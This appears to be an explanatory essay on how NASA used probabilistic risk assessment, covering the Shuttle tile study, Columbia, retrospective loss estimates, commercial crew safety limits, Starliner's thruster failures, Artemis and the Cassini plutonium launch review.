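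In 1996 NASA's administrator asked for a model that the agency's own staff could maintain. Johnson Space Center analysed the orbiter, the winged craft that carries the crew, while Marshall Space Flight Center analysed the main engines, boosters and fuel tank. A panel of outside experts that included Paté-Cornell reviewed the work in 2000. The two centres had used different rules for choosing what to include, so their results could not be compared directly. Both had concentrated on the most critical items, which made the risk look too low, and had generally assumed that the failure of any of these items would destroy the Shuttle, which made it look too high. The analysts also seemed to assume that astronauts made almost no mistakes, while leaving out the chance that they might save a flight. Paté-Cornell and Dillon could not tell whether the total risk estimate was too high or too low.

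### The tile study

One of the most useful Shuttle studies of this period covered only the black tiles that protect the orbiter's underside from the heat of re-entry. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell of Stanford University and her student Paul Fischbeck carried out the analysis. According to Stanford News, NASA received their report in December 1990.

NASA had reason to worry about the tiles, because Atlantis had returned in December 1988 with substantial damage to its lower right side. NASA's Orbiter TPS Damage Review Team investigated and described "a general lack of awareness" of how easily debris could damage tiles, according to *Thermal protection system of the Space Shuttle's orbiter*. Fischbeck later told reporters that between three and 150 tiles were damaged on each of the first 50 flights (Taipei Times, 2003).

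He and Paté-Cornell divided the orbiter's surface into zones. *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle*, a paper they published in 1994, lists the four probabilities they used for each zone:

1. A tile comes off, because debris hits it or because its bond is weak.
2. Neighbouring tiles then come off too.
3. Heat burns through the aluminium skin under the gap.
4. The burn-through disables something vital beneath the skin.

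A hypothetical example with two zones shows why all four probabilities matter. In both zones, a tile has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming off, and if it does, there is a 1 in 10 chance of a large gap. Zone A gets very hot, so a large gap has a 0.5 chance of leading to a burn-through, but a burn-through has only a 0.02 chance of being fatal because there is little under the skin. Zone B is cooler, so the chance of a burn-through is 0.2, but a burn-through there has a 0.5 chance of being fatal because the zone covers hydraulic lines.

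- Zone A: 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 1 in a million
- Zone B: 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1 in 100,000

Temperature alone would not have shown inspectors which tiles to check first, because some of the most critical tiles in the study were outside the hottest areas. About 15 per cent of the tiles accounted for 85 per cent of the tile risk, so each of these was, on average, some 32 times as dangerous as each of the others. The black tiles together accounted for about a tenth of the Shuttle's total risk.

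The study also traced the risk to mistakes in maintenance. A technician might fail to centre a tile in its cavity, or let the adhesive dry before pressing the tile into place. Either mistake could weaken the bond without any visible sign. By the time of the study, only two tiles had come off in flight, and neither loss had damaged the skin. One tile had a weak bond. Only a chemical analysis of the empty cavity showed that debris, probably insulation from the external tank, had hit the other. Marshall managed the tank and the Kennedy Space Center managed the tiles, so different centres were responsible for preventing the debris and repairing the damage.

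Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck recommended inspecting the bonds of the most critical tiles and reinforcing the insulation on the tank and boosters. They calculated that such improvements could cut the risk from tiles by about 70 per cent, which would lower the Shuttle's total risk by roughly 7 per cent. Managers at Kennedy did special testing on some zones, according to Stanford Magazine's *Diagnosing the Shuttle Disaster* (2003), and by 1994 NASA was using the rankings to plan tile maintenance, but the tank's insulation remained a problem.

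### Columbia

On 16 January 2003 a large piece of insulating foam came off Columbia's external tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers reviewing film of the launch noticed the strike the next day. The foam had broken a reinforced carbon panel on the wing's leading edge, and when Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas flowed through the hole, destroying the orbiter and killing all seven astronauts.

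Carnegie Mellon News' *Professor's Study Focused on Space Shuttle Tiles* reported that Fischbeck and Paté-Cornell had warned more than a decade earlier that debris could destroy a Shuttle. They had identified the source of the danger and the way it could destroy an orbiter, but their model covered only tiles, and the foam broke a carbon panel. The Reactor Safety Study had similarly identified the kind of accident that happened at Three Mile Island but had not included that specific accident.

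In 2001 Paté-Cornell and Dillon warned about foam, as the tile study had. They used foam striking the tiles as their example of a danger that analysts could miss if they modelled the Shuttle one part at a time. NASA was then modelling it that way, with different centres responsible for the tank and the orbiter. The model's software could not yet properly handle external events or failures with a shared cause.

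The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that debris had damaged the Shuttle on every flight and that most flights had shed foam, both in violation of the design requirements. Each flight gave NASA another chance to recognise the threat, but repeated safe landings made the damage seem normal. The board saw the same organisational failure behind both accidents. In *The Accident's Organizational Causes*, a chapter of its report, it wrote that safety staff often accepted critical risks "without qualitative or quantitative support", even when they had the tools for a better assessment.

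Jones writes, however, that the formal launch process required data to cancel a flight, and that an experienced engineer's concern was not enough. The burden of proof thus fell on people who thought the Shuttle was unsafe, the reverse of the British rule for reactors. A PRA might have given them a number to cite against the launch schedule, but NASA could have overruled that number too, as it had with the booster data.

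This complicates Jones's argument that ending risk analysis after Apollo caused the Challenger accident. He says that without it NASA accepted a dangerous design, with the crew beside the rockets instead of above them and no means of escape during launch. Calculations might have shown how dangerous those choices were, but NASA also had to promise Congress a cheap vehicle that would fly often. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose work Jones summarises, found that managers had followed the rules when they accepted O-ring damage as a tolerable risk. A PRA would have changed the outcome only if the rules had required managers to act on its results.

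### PRA becomes routine

NASA had begun to formalise PRA before it lost Columbia. Its procedures guide came out in August 2002, five months before Columbia's last launch, and explained the reactor industry's methods with examples from spaceflight. In July 2004 NASA issued the directive NPR 8705.5, which required a full-scope PRA for the Shuttle, the International Space Station, other human spaceflight, nuclear payloads and the Mars programme (NASA, 2004). Managers of less critical missions could do a smaller analysis or none, but had to document the decision.

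The directive required analysts to show how uncertain their results were and which uncertainties mattered for the decision. Managers had to update designs and operating plans to reflect what they learned. If the remaining risk was unacceptable, they had to "consider" changing the project. The directive left programmes and more senior managers to define what was unacceptable.

The Shuttle's own model became the agency's most thorough PRA. By 2009 almost 200 engineers, astronauts, instructors, analysts and managers had contributed, and experts from outside NASA had reviewed the method. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, compared the latest version with one presented in 2006:

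| Cause of losing the vehicle and crew | 2006 model (per flight) | 2009 model (per flight) |
|---|---|---|
| Meteoroids or orbital debris | 1 in 320 | 1 in 277 |
| Main engine failure | 1 in 670 | 1 in 652 |
| Debris during ascent | 1 in 250 | 1 in 840 |
| Crew error during entry | 1 in 910 | 1 in 1,220 |
| Solid rocket motor failure | 1 in 1,530 | 1 in 1,530 |
| All causes | 1 in 67 | 1 in 85 |

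The risk from ascent debris fell by about 70 per cent. Half of the reduction came from changes to the tank that reduced foam loss, and half from new ways to inspect and repair the heat shield in orbit or rescue the crew. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck had recommended changes of this kind to the tank in 1990. Columbia also led analysts to revise their estimates of how easily the carbon panels break. The revision would have roughly doubled the estimated risk from orbital debris if NASA had not introduced inspection, repair and rescue.

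Managers first used the model to judge proposed upgrades, and later used it in prelaunch reviews and in-flight decisions, according to *Use of PRA in Shuttle Decision Making Process*. They also consulted it when deciding whether to fly to the Hubble Space Telescope. The model did not cover spacewalks, payloads or ground work, except for ground errors already reflected in the failure rates.

Hamlin and colleagues gave a 90 per cent range of 1 in 59 to 1 in 123 for the total. They thought their estimate agreed well with the flight record of two losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. This agreement supports the estimate less than it seems to, because the model described the Shuttle as it was in 2009, after NASA had fixed the causes of both accidents, while most of the 129 flights used a more dangerous vehicle. If the repairs had worked, the record should have been noticeably worse than the model's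 estimate.

### One in nine

In 2011, as the programme was ending, NASA's analysts used the model to calculate how dangerous the earlier flights had been. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, passed on the results from the newspaper Florida Today. The chance of disaster had been 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's. By 2011 it was 1 in 90. (Another account of the work, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, gives 1 in 12 for the first flight.)

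The analysts calculated these figures by starting with the modern model and putting back the old design features. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) explains that they used what they had learned from 30 years of flights. The model gave weight to booster joints and foam because each had destroyed a Shuttle. If Challenger's O-ring had held, the same analysts would probably have calculated a lower risk for the same flights. The figures also omit any danger that was never discovered, so hindsight does not necessarily make them too high.

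These odds fit the record, though not closely. At those odds, NASA should have expected to lose 2.6 Shuttles in the first 25 flights, and it lost one. The chance of losing no more than one was about 25 per cent, and the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was only 7 per cent. If the early flights were that dangerous, their crews were lucky, and their safe return gave managers false confidence.

The estimates that NASA had at the time look very different beside the later ones. Benjamin and colleagues collected most of these:

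| Estimate | Chance of losing a Shuttle per flight |
|---|---|
| NASA management before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 |
| Analysis by the Wiggins company, early 1980s | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Weatherwax's analysis | 1 in 35 |
| Study for Galileo, 1989, ascent only | 1 in 78 |
| First PRA of a whole mission, 1995 | 1 in 76 to 1 in 230 |
| Limited PRA, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| Retrospective study, first nine flights | 1 in 9 |
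| Retrospective study, flights 10 to 25 | 1 in 10 |

The redesign after Challenger cut the risk, as estimated in retrospect, by about 40 per cent, to roughly 1 in 17. The 1989 study, published soon after flights resumed, put the risk at less than a quarter of that, though it covered only the ascent. Even analysts who used the right method and had just seen an accident apparently underestimated the risk.

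To estimate how much of the early risk was unrecognised, Benjamin and colleagues replaced the model's early probabilities for booster failure and foam strikes, the causes of the two accidents, with modern ones. This was a rough guide to what analysts would have assumed if neither accident had happened. The resulting risk just before Challenger's last flight was about a fifth of the full risk, so a careful PRA in January 1986 would have given odds of about 1 in 50.

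That helps to explain the 10,000-fold gap between the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 and the retrospective estimate of 1 in 10. By this reckoning, a PRA could have raised the managers' estimate by a factor of 2,000 without hindsight, and only the remaining factor of five depended on the accidents. The Shuttle's programme manager, John Shannon, told Florida Today that "there was no way to know at the time" what the real risk was. NASA could not have known the exact figure, but it had enough evidence to know that its own estimate was absurdly low.

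Even the factor of five may overstate how much of the risk was unknowable. The modern value for a solid rocket motor is 1 in 1,530, but an analyst in 1986 who used Ullian's record would have entered 1 in 50 for each booster. Weatherwax's total was already 1 in 35. Benjamin and colleagues call these risks "unknown or underappreciated", and "underappreciated" describes the booster risk better.

They found a similar pattern in other rockets. The initial risk of the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz launchers was about ten times what the known problems would have suggested, and for the American Atlas it was about three times. For Delta there was hardly any difference, because its designers had started from the earlier Thor, which failed in five of its first ten launches, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

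Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the total risk of a new launcher typically halves in about 40 flights, but Hamlin's results show why a new programme cannot rely on this. The Shuttle's risk hardly changed over the first 25 flights because nobody had fixed its main causes, and it then fell in steps after accidents and redesigns. The total risk also rose by about 80 per cent in the late 1990s, because more foam came off the tank after NASA stopped using Freon to apply it, to comply with a government directive.

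Benjamin and colleagues therefore want designers to leave a margin for risks that their models miss. Suppose, for example, that an agency will accept a 1 in 100 chance of losing a crew and expects the actual risk to be five times the calculated risk, as it was for the Shuttle. The calculated risk on the first flight should be no more than 1 in 500. A vehicle built from parts with long flight records might need a smaller margin. But if its designers combine those parts in a new way, they can learn little from the records about how one part might damage another, as foam from the tank damaged Columbia's wing.

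## Limits on the risk of losing a crew in commercial flights

NASA had no vehicle of its own to carry astronauts to the International Space Station after the Shuttle retired in 2011, so it bought seats from Russia. In 2014 it signed contracts worth up to $6.8 billion with Boeing and SpaceX, which were each to build a capsule and fly crews to the station. The contracts limited the calculated probability of loss of crew (LOC), defined as the death or permanent disability of anyone aboard, to at most 1 in 270 for a 210-day mission. NASA officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that the agency had never before used this measure as a safety threshold (*NASA Commercial Crew Program*, 2018).

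### Where 1 in 270 came from

The figure came from Constellation, NASA's cancelled programme to return to the Moon. NASA kept it "to keep an even playing field", according to minutes of its outside safety advisers, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, quoted in NASASpaceflight's *NASA evaluating CCP Loss Of Crew and Mishap procedures* (2015). The panel had already doubted the figure under Constellation.

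By the end of the Shuttle programme, NASA estimated the risk of losing a crew at about 1 in 90 per flight. The new capsules therefore had to be three times as safe on a mission about fifteen times as long. The limit still allowed more than twice as much risk as an earlier benchmark proposed for the Shuttle's successors, according to Fox Business' *NASA's Latest Capsules Expected to Pose Greater Risks Transporting Astronauts*.

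NASA also set separate limits for ascent and entry, so that a company could not use a very safe launch to make up for a dangerous descent. NASA's Ed Mango, who ran the programme, gave the limit as 1 in 500 for each phase in an interview published by Boing Boing (2011), but *1 in 30 artemis greatness and risk*, an essay written after the Artemis II launch, quotes a requirement of 1 in 1,000 for each.

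The stricter pair fits the overall limit of 1 in 270 better. Two risks of 1 in 500 add up to 1 in 250, which exceeds that limit even before counting the risk in orbit. If each risk is 1 in 1,000 instead, about 1 in 590 remains for the 210 days at the station.

Most of the risk in orbit comes from meteoroids and debris. A docked capsule is exposed to them for months, and a small hole in its heat shield could kill the crew during reentry. Using a 2009 model, NASA had estimated this risk at 1 in 277 for a single short flight of the Shuttle, a much larger target. That is nearly the total risk allowed for a capsule mission.

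### Calculating the risk of a new vehicle

Neither company could prove by flying that it met the limit. To be 95 per cent confident that the risk was below 1 in 270, a company would have needed to fly about 800 missions in a row without losing anyone. Benjamin and colleagues note that testing complete vehicles under flight conditions can expose unexpected interactions between parts, but such tests cost too much to repeat often enough to demonstrate a low probability.

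The companies had to rely on PRA. In a 2017 presentation on NASA's methods, Boyer explains that analysts use a component's own failure history when possible and otherwise the best generic data. Even the Shuttle rarely provided enough data to estimate common-cause failures, so its analysts took most of those estimates from an NRC report.

SpaceX's rocket did have a flight record. By May 2020, 83 of 84 Falcon 9 missions had reached orbit, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA review clears SpaceX crew capsule for first astronaut mission* (2020). If the rocket failed once in 84 flights, the capsule's escape system would have to save the crew in 11 out of 12 failures to keep the risk of ascent near 1 in 1,000:

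1/84 × 1/12 ≈ 1/1,000

SpaceX tested the escape system from the launch pad in 2015 and in flight in January 2020. Between those tests, in April 2019, a capsule exploded on the ground as engineers prepared to fire its escape engines. Oxidiser had leaked through a valve into the helium lines, and when the system pressurised, the helium drove it back into a titanium valve, causing the explosion. Investigators discovered new information about how titanium parts can ignite, and SpaceX replaced the valve with a single-use disk that bursts open. The system meant to save crews from rocket failures had a fault that could have killed them, and a PRA based on earlier knowledge would probably have missed it.

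NASA supplied the orbital debris model and planned its own analyses to check the companies' results. It updated the model in 2014, after setting the limit. The new version, which covered more orbits and particle sizes and accounted for the density of the debris, made the limit harder to meet.

### Four offices, four tests

GAO found in 2018 that different parts of NASA planned to judge the capsules by different limits and assumptions. Some would account for camera inspections at the station, which could reveal debris damage before the crew went home, and others would not.

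A hypothetical capsule shows how much this could matter. Suppose ascent and entry each carry a 10 in 10,000 risk of losing the crew. The old debris model adds 15 in 10,000 and the new one adds 35 in 10,000, and inspections would prevent half of the deaths from debris.

| Who was judging | Limit | Debris model | Inspections counted? | Result for the invented capsule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency certification | 1 in 150 | New | Yes | 1 in 267: passes |
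| Programme office | 1 in 270 | Old | No | 1 in 286: passes |
| Contracting officer, for Boeing | 1 in 270 | Old | No | 1 in 286: passes |
| Contracting officer, for SpaceX | 1 in 270 | New | No | 1 in 182: fails |
| Programme's chief safety officer | 1 in 200 | New | No | 1 in 182: fails |

The 1 in 150 limit came from a May 2011 NASA memo, which called for a review of whether to end the programme if a vehicle missed the limit. NASA told GAO that 1 in 270 was the requirement that applied and that the programme would request a waiver for any capsule that did not meet it. GAO replied that this did not settle which debris model to use or whether to count inspections.

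GAO also objected that the programme's chief safety officer had two conflicting jobs. He helped manage safety within the programme's budget and schedule, but was supposed to oversee the programme independently. NASA split the jobs between two people after July 2018.

### Results for Crew Dragon and Starliner

In May 2017 the safety panel said neither Boeing nor SpaceX had yet met the limit, according to *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold*. By September 2018 executives of both companies believed their vehicles met it, according to *Commercial Crew Providers Believe They Now Meet NASA Safety Requirements*. NASA later documented that Boeing's Starliner met its contract requirement in August 2019 and SpaceX's Crew Dragon in March 2020, according to GAO. Neither spacecraft should therefore have needed a waiver.

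NASA estimated a 1 in 276 chance of losing the crew on Crew Dragon's first flight with astronauts, in May 2020, and a 1 in 60 chance of failing to reach the station but bringing the crew home safely. The first estimate included the benefit of inspections, which GAO had said the contract excluded. If inspections lowered the total risk by more than about 2 per cent, Dragon would have missed the 1 in 270 limit without them. The flight was also due to last only one to four months. If the estimate covered that shorter stay, the risk on a 210-day mission would have been higher.

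A difference of 2 per cent means little. If Dragon's real risk was at first five times the calculated risk, as Benjamin and colleagues estimated for the Shuttle before Challenger, it was about 1 in 55. By February 2026 NASA had launched crews on Dragon 13 times, not counting private missions, without losing anyone. The chance of that is 79 per cent if the risk is 1 in 55 and 95 per cent if it is 1 in 276, so the record can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

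GAO gives no figure for Starliner. NASA accepted that the capsule met the limit four months before its first test flight. That flight, in December 2019, carried no crew and failed to reach the station.

### Starliner's flight with a crew

Starliner first carried astronauts on 5 June 2024. Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams were to spend eight to 14 days in space. As they approached the station the next day, five thrusters failed. The capsule could no longer move forward, and the crew had less control over where it pointed. The crew and ground controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked. Investigators later concluded that backing away or returning to Earth at once could have been more dangerous than docking, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*.

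Five thrusters are unlikely to fail together by coincidence. Analysts often estimate such common-cause failures from generic data, but thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's earlier, uncrewed test flights. An analyst should have given that record more weight than any generic figure.

Tests before the 2019 flight had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than Boeing had qualified them for. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the problem. Failure rates from normal operation are a poor guide to how often overheating thrusters fail, so even a PRA that included thruster failures could have greatly underestimated this risk.

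Poor investigations of the earlier failures may have made this worse. According to NASASpaceflight (2026), the investigations often stopped at the immediate cause, and some got even that wrong. An analyst who believes engineers have fixed a fault has reason to give past failures less weight, so a mistaken diagnosis can leave the fault in place and also lower the calculated risk.

Nobody died, so the flight does not prove that Starliner's risk of losing a crew exceeded the limit of 1 in 270. But if, hypothetically, such a failure happened on one flight in 10 and killed the crew in one of every 20 cases, it alone would add a risk of 1 in 200, which is more than the limit allows.

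### Bringing the capsule back empty

NASA and Boeing spent the summer testing thrusters in space and on the ground. SpaceNews reported that engineers wanted to understand how the thrusters heated up inside their housings so they could predict whether the thrusters would work on the way home. On 24 August NASA decided to return Starliner without its crew. Steve Stich, the programme's manager, said the decision came down to "needing a higher level of certainty", according to NASA.

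He was describing uncertainty about the risk, not an estimate that had exceeded a limit. Because the astronauts could wait for a Dragon, NASA did not have to show that Starliner was too dangerous, only that nobody could show with confidence that the thrusters would work. The 1 in 270 figure was of little use for this decision because it was calculated before the failures.

Starliner landed safely in September, although one of the 12 thrusters on the crew module failed during the return. Stich said at the time that a backup thruster had prevented any loss of performance, and officials said that the astronauts would have survived, according to The Space Review. But the investigators reported in 2026 that the failure had left one thruster to control that direction of movement, and that losing it would have killed a crew.

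NASA released their report on 19 February 2026 and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The report blamed poor systems engineering at Boeing, NASA's early "hands-off approach" to the companies, and a culture that accepted more risk to keep two providers. Some interviewees felt that NASA had to prove the capsule was unsafe, rather than Boeing having to prove it was safe, much as Shuttle engineers had felt before both accidents.

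The safety panel's assessment of the flight changed as more information came out. Its annual report on 2024 commended NASA's handling of the flight, according to Tribou's *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*. In December 2025, panel members criticised NASA for not declaring a mishap during the flight. They said this had left people unsure who was responsible for deciding on the crew's return.

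### What the limit achieved

The best argument for the limit is that it changed the designs. GAO reported that both companies added shielding against debris to improve their results. A designer with a limited weight budget can use a PRA to compare extra shielding with, for example, another backup valve, and a contractual limit gives the company a reason to pay for the better choice. The programme's manager told GAO that the loss-of-crew metric worked best as a design tool. The safety panel similarly warned against treating it as an absolute measure of risk in operation.

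The argument against a limit is that a company can also meet it by changing the model rather than the capsule, for example by counting inspections or using an older debris model. Inspections do make a crew safer if there is another way home, so counting them can be legitimate, but NASA needed to settle the rules before seeing the results. A limit also gives companies more reason to work on the risks that analysts have modelled. Extra shielding lowers the calculated risk, but proving that a thruster can withstand heat does not if the model already assumes that it can.

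There is no evidence that either company manipulated its PRA. The Starliner case suggests that NASA should have treated the calculation and the thrusters' qualification as separate requirements, so that a good result on one could not excuse a failure on the other. In 2018 NASA agreed to GAO's request to document what it had learned from using the limit, but in August 2025 officials still planned to do so after Starliner's certification review.

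### Artemis

NASA was more reluctant to give a number for Artemis II, which launched four astronauts on a flight around the Moon on 1 April 2026. It had put the risk for the Orion capsule at 1 in 125 before the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022, according to KRDO. When reporters asked for an Artemis II figure in March 2026, Lori Glaze, one of the officials in charge, replied, "I wouldn't actually put a number on it." Wall's *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* (2026) reports that John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said only that the chance of the mission not going as planned was probably between 1 in 2 and 1 in 50.

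Honeycutt doubted that NASA understood what its loss-of-crew figures meant. He said that NASA's models ranked space debris as the greatest danger even though the last two disasters had begun during launch. Two accidents are too few to disprove the ranking, and both led to repairs that made launches safer. But it is much easier to calculate how often debris will hit a spacecraft than to estimate the chance of an unknown fault in a rocket, so debris may rank first partly because the models account for it more fully.

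NASA's limits on the risk of losing a crew in each of the first two Artemis Moon landings are 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 for the whole mission, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk*, which reported on a review published in March 2026. That leaves about 1 in 120 for the launch, the journey there and the return. The whole-mission limit allows nine times as much risk as the 1 in 270 in the commercial contracts, but a third of the 1 in 10 that the inspector general gives for Apollo.

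The inspector general was also concerned that the landers' uncrewed test flights would not "test like you fly", according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS*. In February NASA had added a test in Earth orbit before the first landing. One successful test flight would be weak evidence that a lander met the 1 in 40 limit, since even a lander that failed one time in ten would probably pass. Test flights can be more useful for revealing faults missing from the PRA, but only if they closely resemble crewed missions.

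## Approving the launch of nuclear power sources

NASA avoided calculating the probability of losing a Shuttle until after Challenger, but the government had long calculated the risk of launching nuclear material. Bennett, in *Safety Aspects of Thermoelectrics in Space*, dates the use of PRA for nuclear-powered spacecraft to the mid-1960s, several years before the Reactor Safety Study. Analysts estimated the danger to people on the ground, and officials used the results to decide whether to approve a particular launch.

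Some spacecraft need nuclear power because sunlight weakens with distance from the Sun. At Saturn it is about a ninetieth as strong as at Earth. According to GAO's *Power Sources for Deep Space Probes* (1998), engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory concluded that solar panels for the Cassini mission to Saturn would be too heavy for the rocket, would make the spacecraft hard to manoeuvre and might not last 12 years. Cassini instead carried three radioisotope thermoelectric generators, which turn the heat of decaying plutonium-238 into electricity. They held 72 pounds of plutonium dioxide. The main health risk is that an accident might turn some of this fuel into particles small enough to inhale.

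### The satellite lost in 1964

Day explains in *Nuclear Transit* that the US Navy's Transit navigation satellites were meant to last five years, and engineers doubted that solar cells and batteries would last that long. Some of the satellites therefore carried plutonium generators. On 21 April 1964, one of these satellites failed to reach orbit. Its generator held about a kilogram of plutonium and was designed to burn up on re-entry, scattering the fuel thinly through the atmosphere.

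The generator worked as designed. According to SpaceNews, it spread 17,000 curies of plutonium around the globe, which raised the total in the environment by 4 per cent. *Space Solar Power Review* (1989) reports that studies in four countries found no measurable effect on health. That is weak reassurance, because nobody could detect even several thousand extra cancers among the world's total.

Engineers then reversed the approach and built generators to keep their fuel contained. One reason for the change, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Atomic Power in Space* (2026), was that later missions needed far more plutonium. In Cassini's generators, the fuel was a ceramic that tends to break into pieces too large to inhale. Each pellet had an iridium shell, and layers of graphite protected the shells from heat and impact.

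Two accidents tested the new approach. In 1968 a weather satellite's rocket failed after launch. Divers recovered the plutonium intact from the seabed off California, and NASA used it on a later mission. In 1970 the generator from Apollo 13 fell into the Pacific near the Tonga Trench, and monitoring detected no release of plutonium.

### Two analyses and a White House decision

A presidential directive of December 1977 set the rules for Galileo and Cassini. A launch with more than 20 curies of the more toxic radioactive materials needed the President's approval. Getting it took three steps:

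1. The Department of Energy, which supplied the generators, produced a safety analysis report in preliminary, updated and final versions.
2. An Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Panel, formed for that one mission, evaluated the risk and wrote a separate report.
3. The head of the agency sponsoring the mission asked the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for approval. The office's director could grant it or refer the decision to the President.

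The panel's coordinators came from safety offices in NASA and the Departments of Defense and Energy, so some worked for agencies that wanted the launch. A coordinator from the Environmental Protection Agency joined for Cassini, and the NRC supplied a technical adviser. About 50 specialists supported the panel, in groups covering launch failures, re-entry, the generators, weather and health. The panel gave the White House a second estimate of the risk but did not recommend for or against a launch. Officials weighed that estimate against the mission's benefits.

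Estimates of the Shuttle's booster risk rose sharply after the Challenger accident. Before it, NASA's safety analysts had put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000. For Galileo, which a Shuttle launched towards Jupiter in 1989, an analysis that Bennett reproduces put it at about 1 in 260. The chance of any accident was 1.63 per cent, mostly from the upper stage that would push Galileo out of Earth orbit. The Shuttle accounted for about 1 in 156, half the median of 1 in 78 in the April 1989 study of the Shuttle's ascent for the same launch.

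### Cassini's odds

Cassini's Titan IV rocket could not send it straight to Saturn, so the spacecraft would fly past Venus twice, then Earth and Jupiter, gaining speed from each planet's gravity. If it hit the atmosphere during the Earth flyby, it would be travelling fast enough for the heat to damage the generators.

NASA published these estimates in June 1997, in the final supplement to its environmental impact statement:

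| Stage | Chance of an accident that threatens the plutonium | Chance of a release | Average cancer deaths over 50 years after a release | Share of expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 19,200 | 0.11 | 2% |
| Early launch | 1 in 160 | 1 in 1,490 | 0.08 | 22% |
| Late launch and Earth orbit | 1 in 48 | 1 in 476 | 0.04 | 37% |
| Earth flyby | 1 in 1.25 million | 1 in 1.25 million | 120 | 39% |

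The flyby was by far the least likely source of a release, yet it contributed the most expected deaths:

0.0000008 × 120 ≈ 0.0001

The total for the mission was 0.00025, or one death in every 4,000 such missions.

JPL reduced the flyby risk by aiming Cassini well away from Earth and steering it closer only in the last 50 days. If controllers lost contact before then, the spacecraft would miss Earth. NASA could have avoided the flyby by launching in March 2001 on a route that used only Venus. Cassini would then have reached Saturn in 2011 instead of 2004, and there would still have been a small risk of it hitting Earth much later.

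### From 2,300 deaths to 120

In its 1995 environmental statement, NASA had estimated that a flyby accident could cause 2,300 cancer deaths. The 1997 analysis lowered the figure to 120 because more detailed study of re-entry indicated that more of the generators' parts would survive, so less plutonium would vaporise at high altitude. The two figures may also measure different things, since 120 is an average and the physicist Michio Kaku, in *A Scientific Critique of the Accident Risks from the Cassini Space Mission*, described 2,300 as the toll of a maximum accident. But only 1 per cent of the flyby releases in the 1997 analysis caused more than 450 deaths, so this difference cannot explain most of the drop.

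The launch estimates changed less. A STOP CASSINI Newsletter (1997) from the protest campaign quoted JPL's earlier figures of a 1 in 20 chance of launch failure and a 1 in 25 chance that a failure would cause a release, or 1 in 500 overall. The final figure for all launch stages was slightly higher, about 1 in 355.

Kaku argued that the estimate of 2,300 deaths could be too low by a factor of 100, and that a maximum accident might therefore kill more than 200,000 people. He also objected that NASA had given no error bars and wanted smaller, solar-powered missions. The Christian Science Monitor's opinion article *The Risk of Cassini Probe Plutonium* quoted higher estimates. John Gofman, a medical physicist, estimated up to 1 million deaths, and Ernest Sternglass, a radiological physicist, estimated 40 million.

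In 1997, NASA wrote that the expected number of deaths could be two orders of magnitude higher or lower than its best estimate, though its table shows a range from about 80 times higher to 28 times lower. For the flyby alone, the upper figure was about 50 times the best estimate. If all of that uncertainty were in the death toll rather than the probability of an accident, a flyby accident would kill some 6,000 or 7,000 people, far fewer than Kaku feared.

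The 1964 accident cannot settle the disagreement. Cassini carried about 400,000 curies, about 24 times as much as the satellite lost in 1964. If dispersing all of Cassini's material would kill 200,000 people, the earlier accident would have killed about 8,000 over several decades, too few to detect. NASA assumed that cancer risk is proportional to dose, even at the smallest doses, but said in a fact sheet, *Explaining The Risks of The Cassini Mission*, that this might overstate the deaths.

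At a re-entry probability of 8 in 10 million, Kaku's 200,000 deaths would mean 0.16 expected deaths, and Sternglass's 40 million would mean 32. The expected harm would therefore be large only if the death toll was extreme or re-entry was much more likely than estimated. The re-entry estimate was also open to challenge, because no flight record could confirm a probability that small. A separate group of experts called the estimate sound and reasonable. In *Probabilistic Analysis of the Inadvertent Reentry*, Frank (2000) stressed how far analysts had to extrapolate from what they knew.

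NASA also said that natural radiation was 100,000 times more likely to give a person fatal cancer than the riskiest stage of the mission was. This was true by its own estimates, but it did not answer the protesters, because a tiny risk to each of billions of people could still mean 120 deaths.

### What the second analysis added

GAO reported that Cassini's review panel ran its own calculations and found no significant differences from the project's. GAO did not check the estimates itself. The White House approved the launch in October 1997, and Cassini lifted off on the 15th. It passed Earth safely in August 1999.

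The clearest disagreement came seven years earlier, over Ulysses, a spacecraft sent to study the Sun. The panel's weather group objected to the project's method for calculating how escaped plutonium would spread and settle, and tested a different one. The panel also wrote a two-volume analysis of uncertainty. It still concluded that the risk was small and that the mission would raise a person's lifetime chance of dying from cancer from 20 per cent to at most 20.00015 per cent.

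The second analysis did not change the decision in either case. It may have improved the first analysis, because the panel read successive drafts and told the project what it wanted to see in the next. Their final agreement is therefore partly a result of the review, and a poor measure of how many mistakes the panel caught. The main advantage of the second analysis was that the White House did not have to rely on the agencies that wanted to launch. The reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study, by contrast, could only comment on a draft.

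GAO did not give a cost for this process. The panel for Cassini formed soon after the programme began in October 1989. The review therefore lasted eight years and involved about 50 experts at some point, though much of it ran alongside the spacecraft's development. When the White House changed the process in 2019, its science director, Kelvin Droegemeier, said the aim was rigour "without excessive redundancy or wasted time and cost", according to the American Institute of Physics.

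### The 2019 policy

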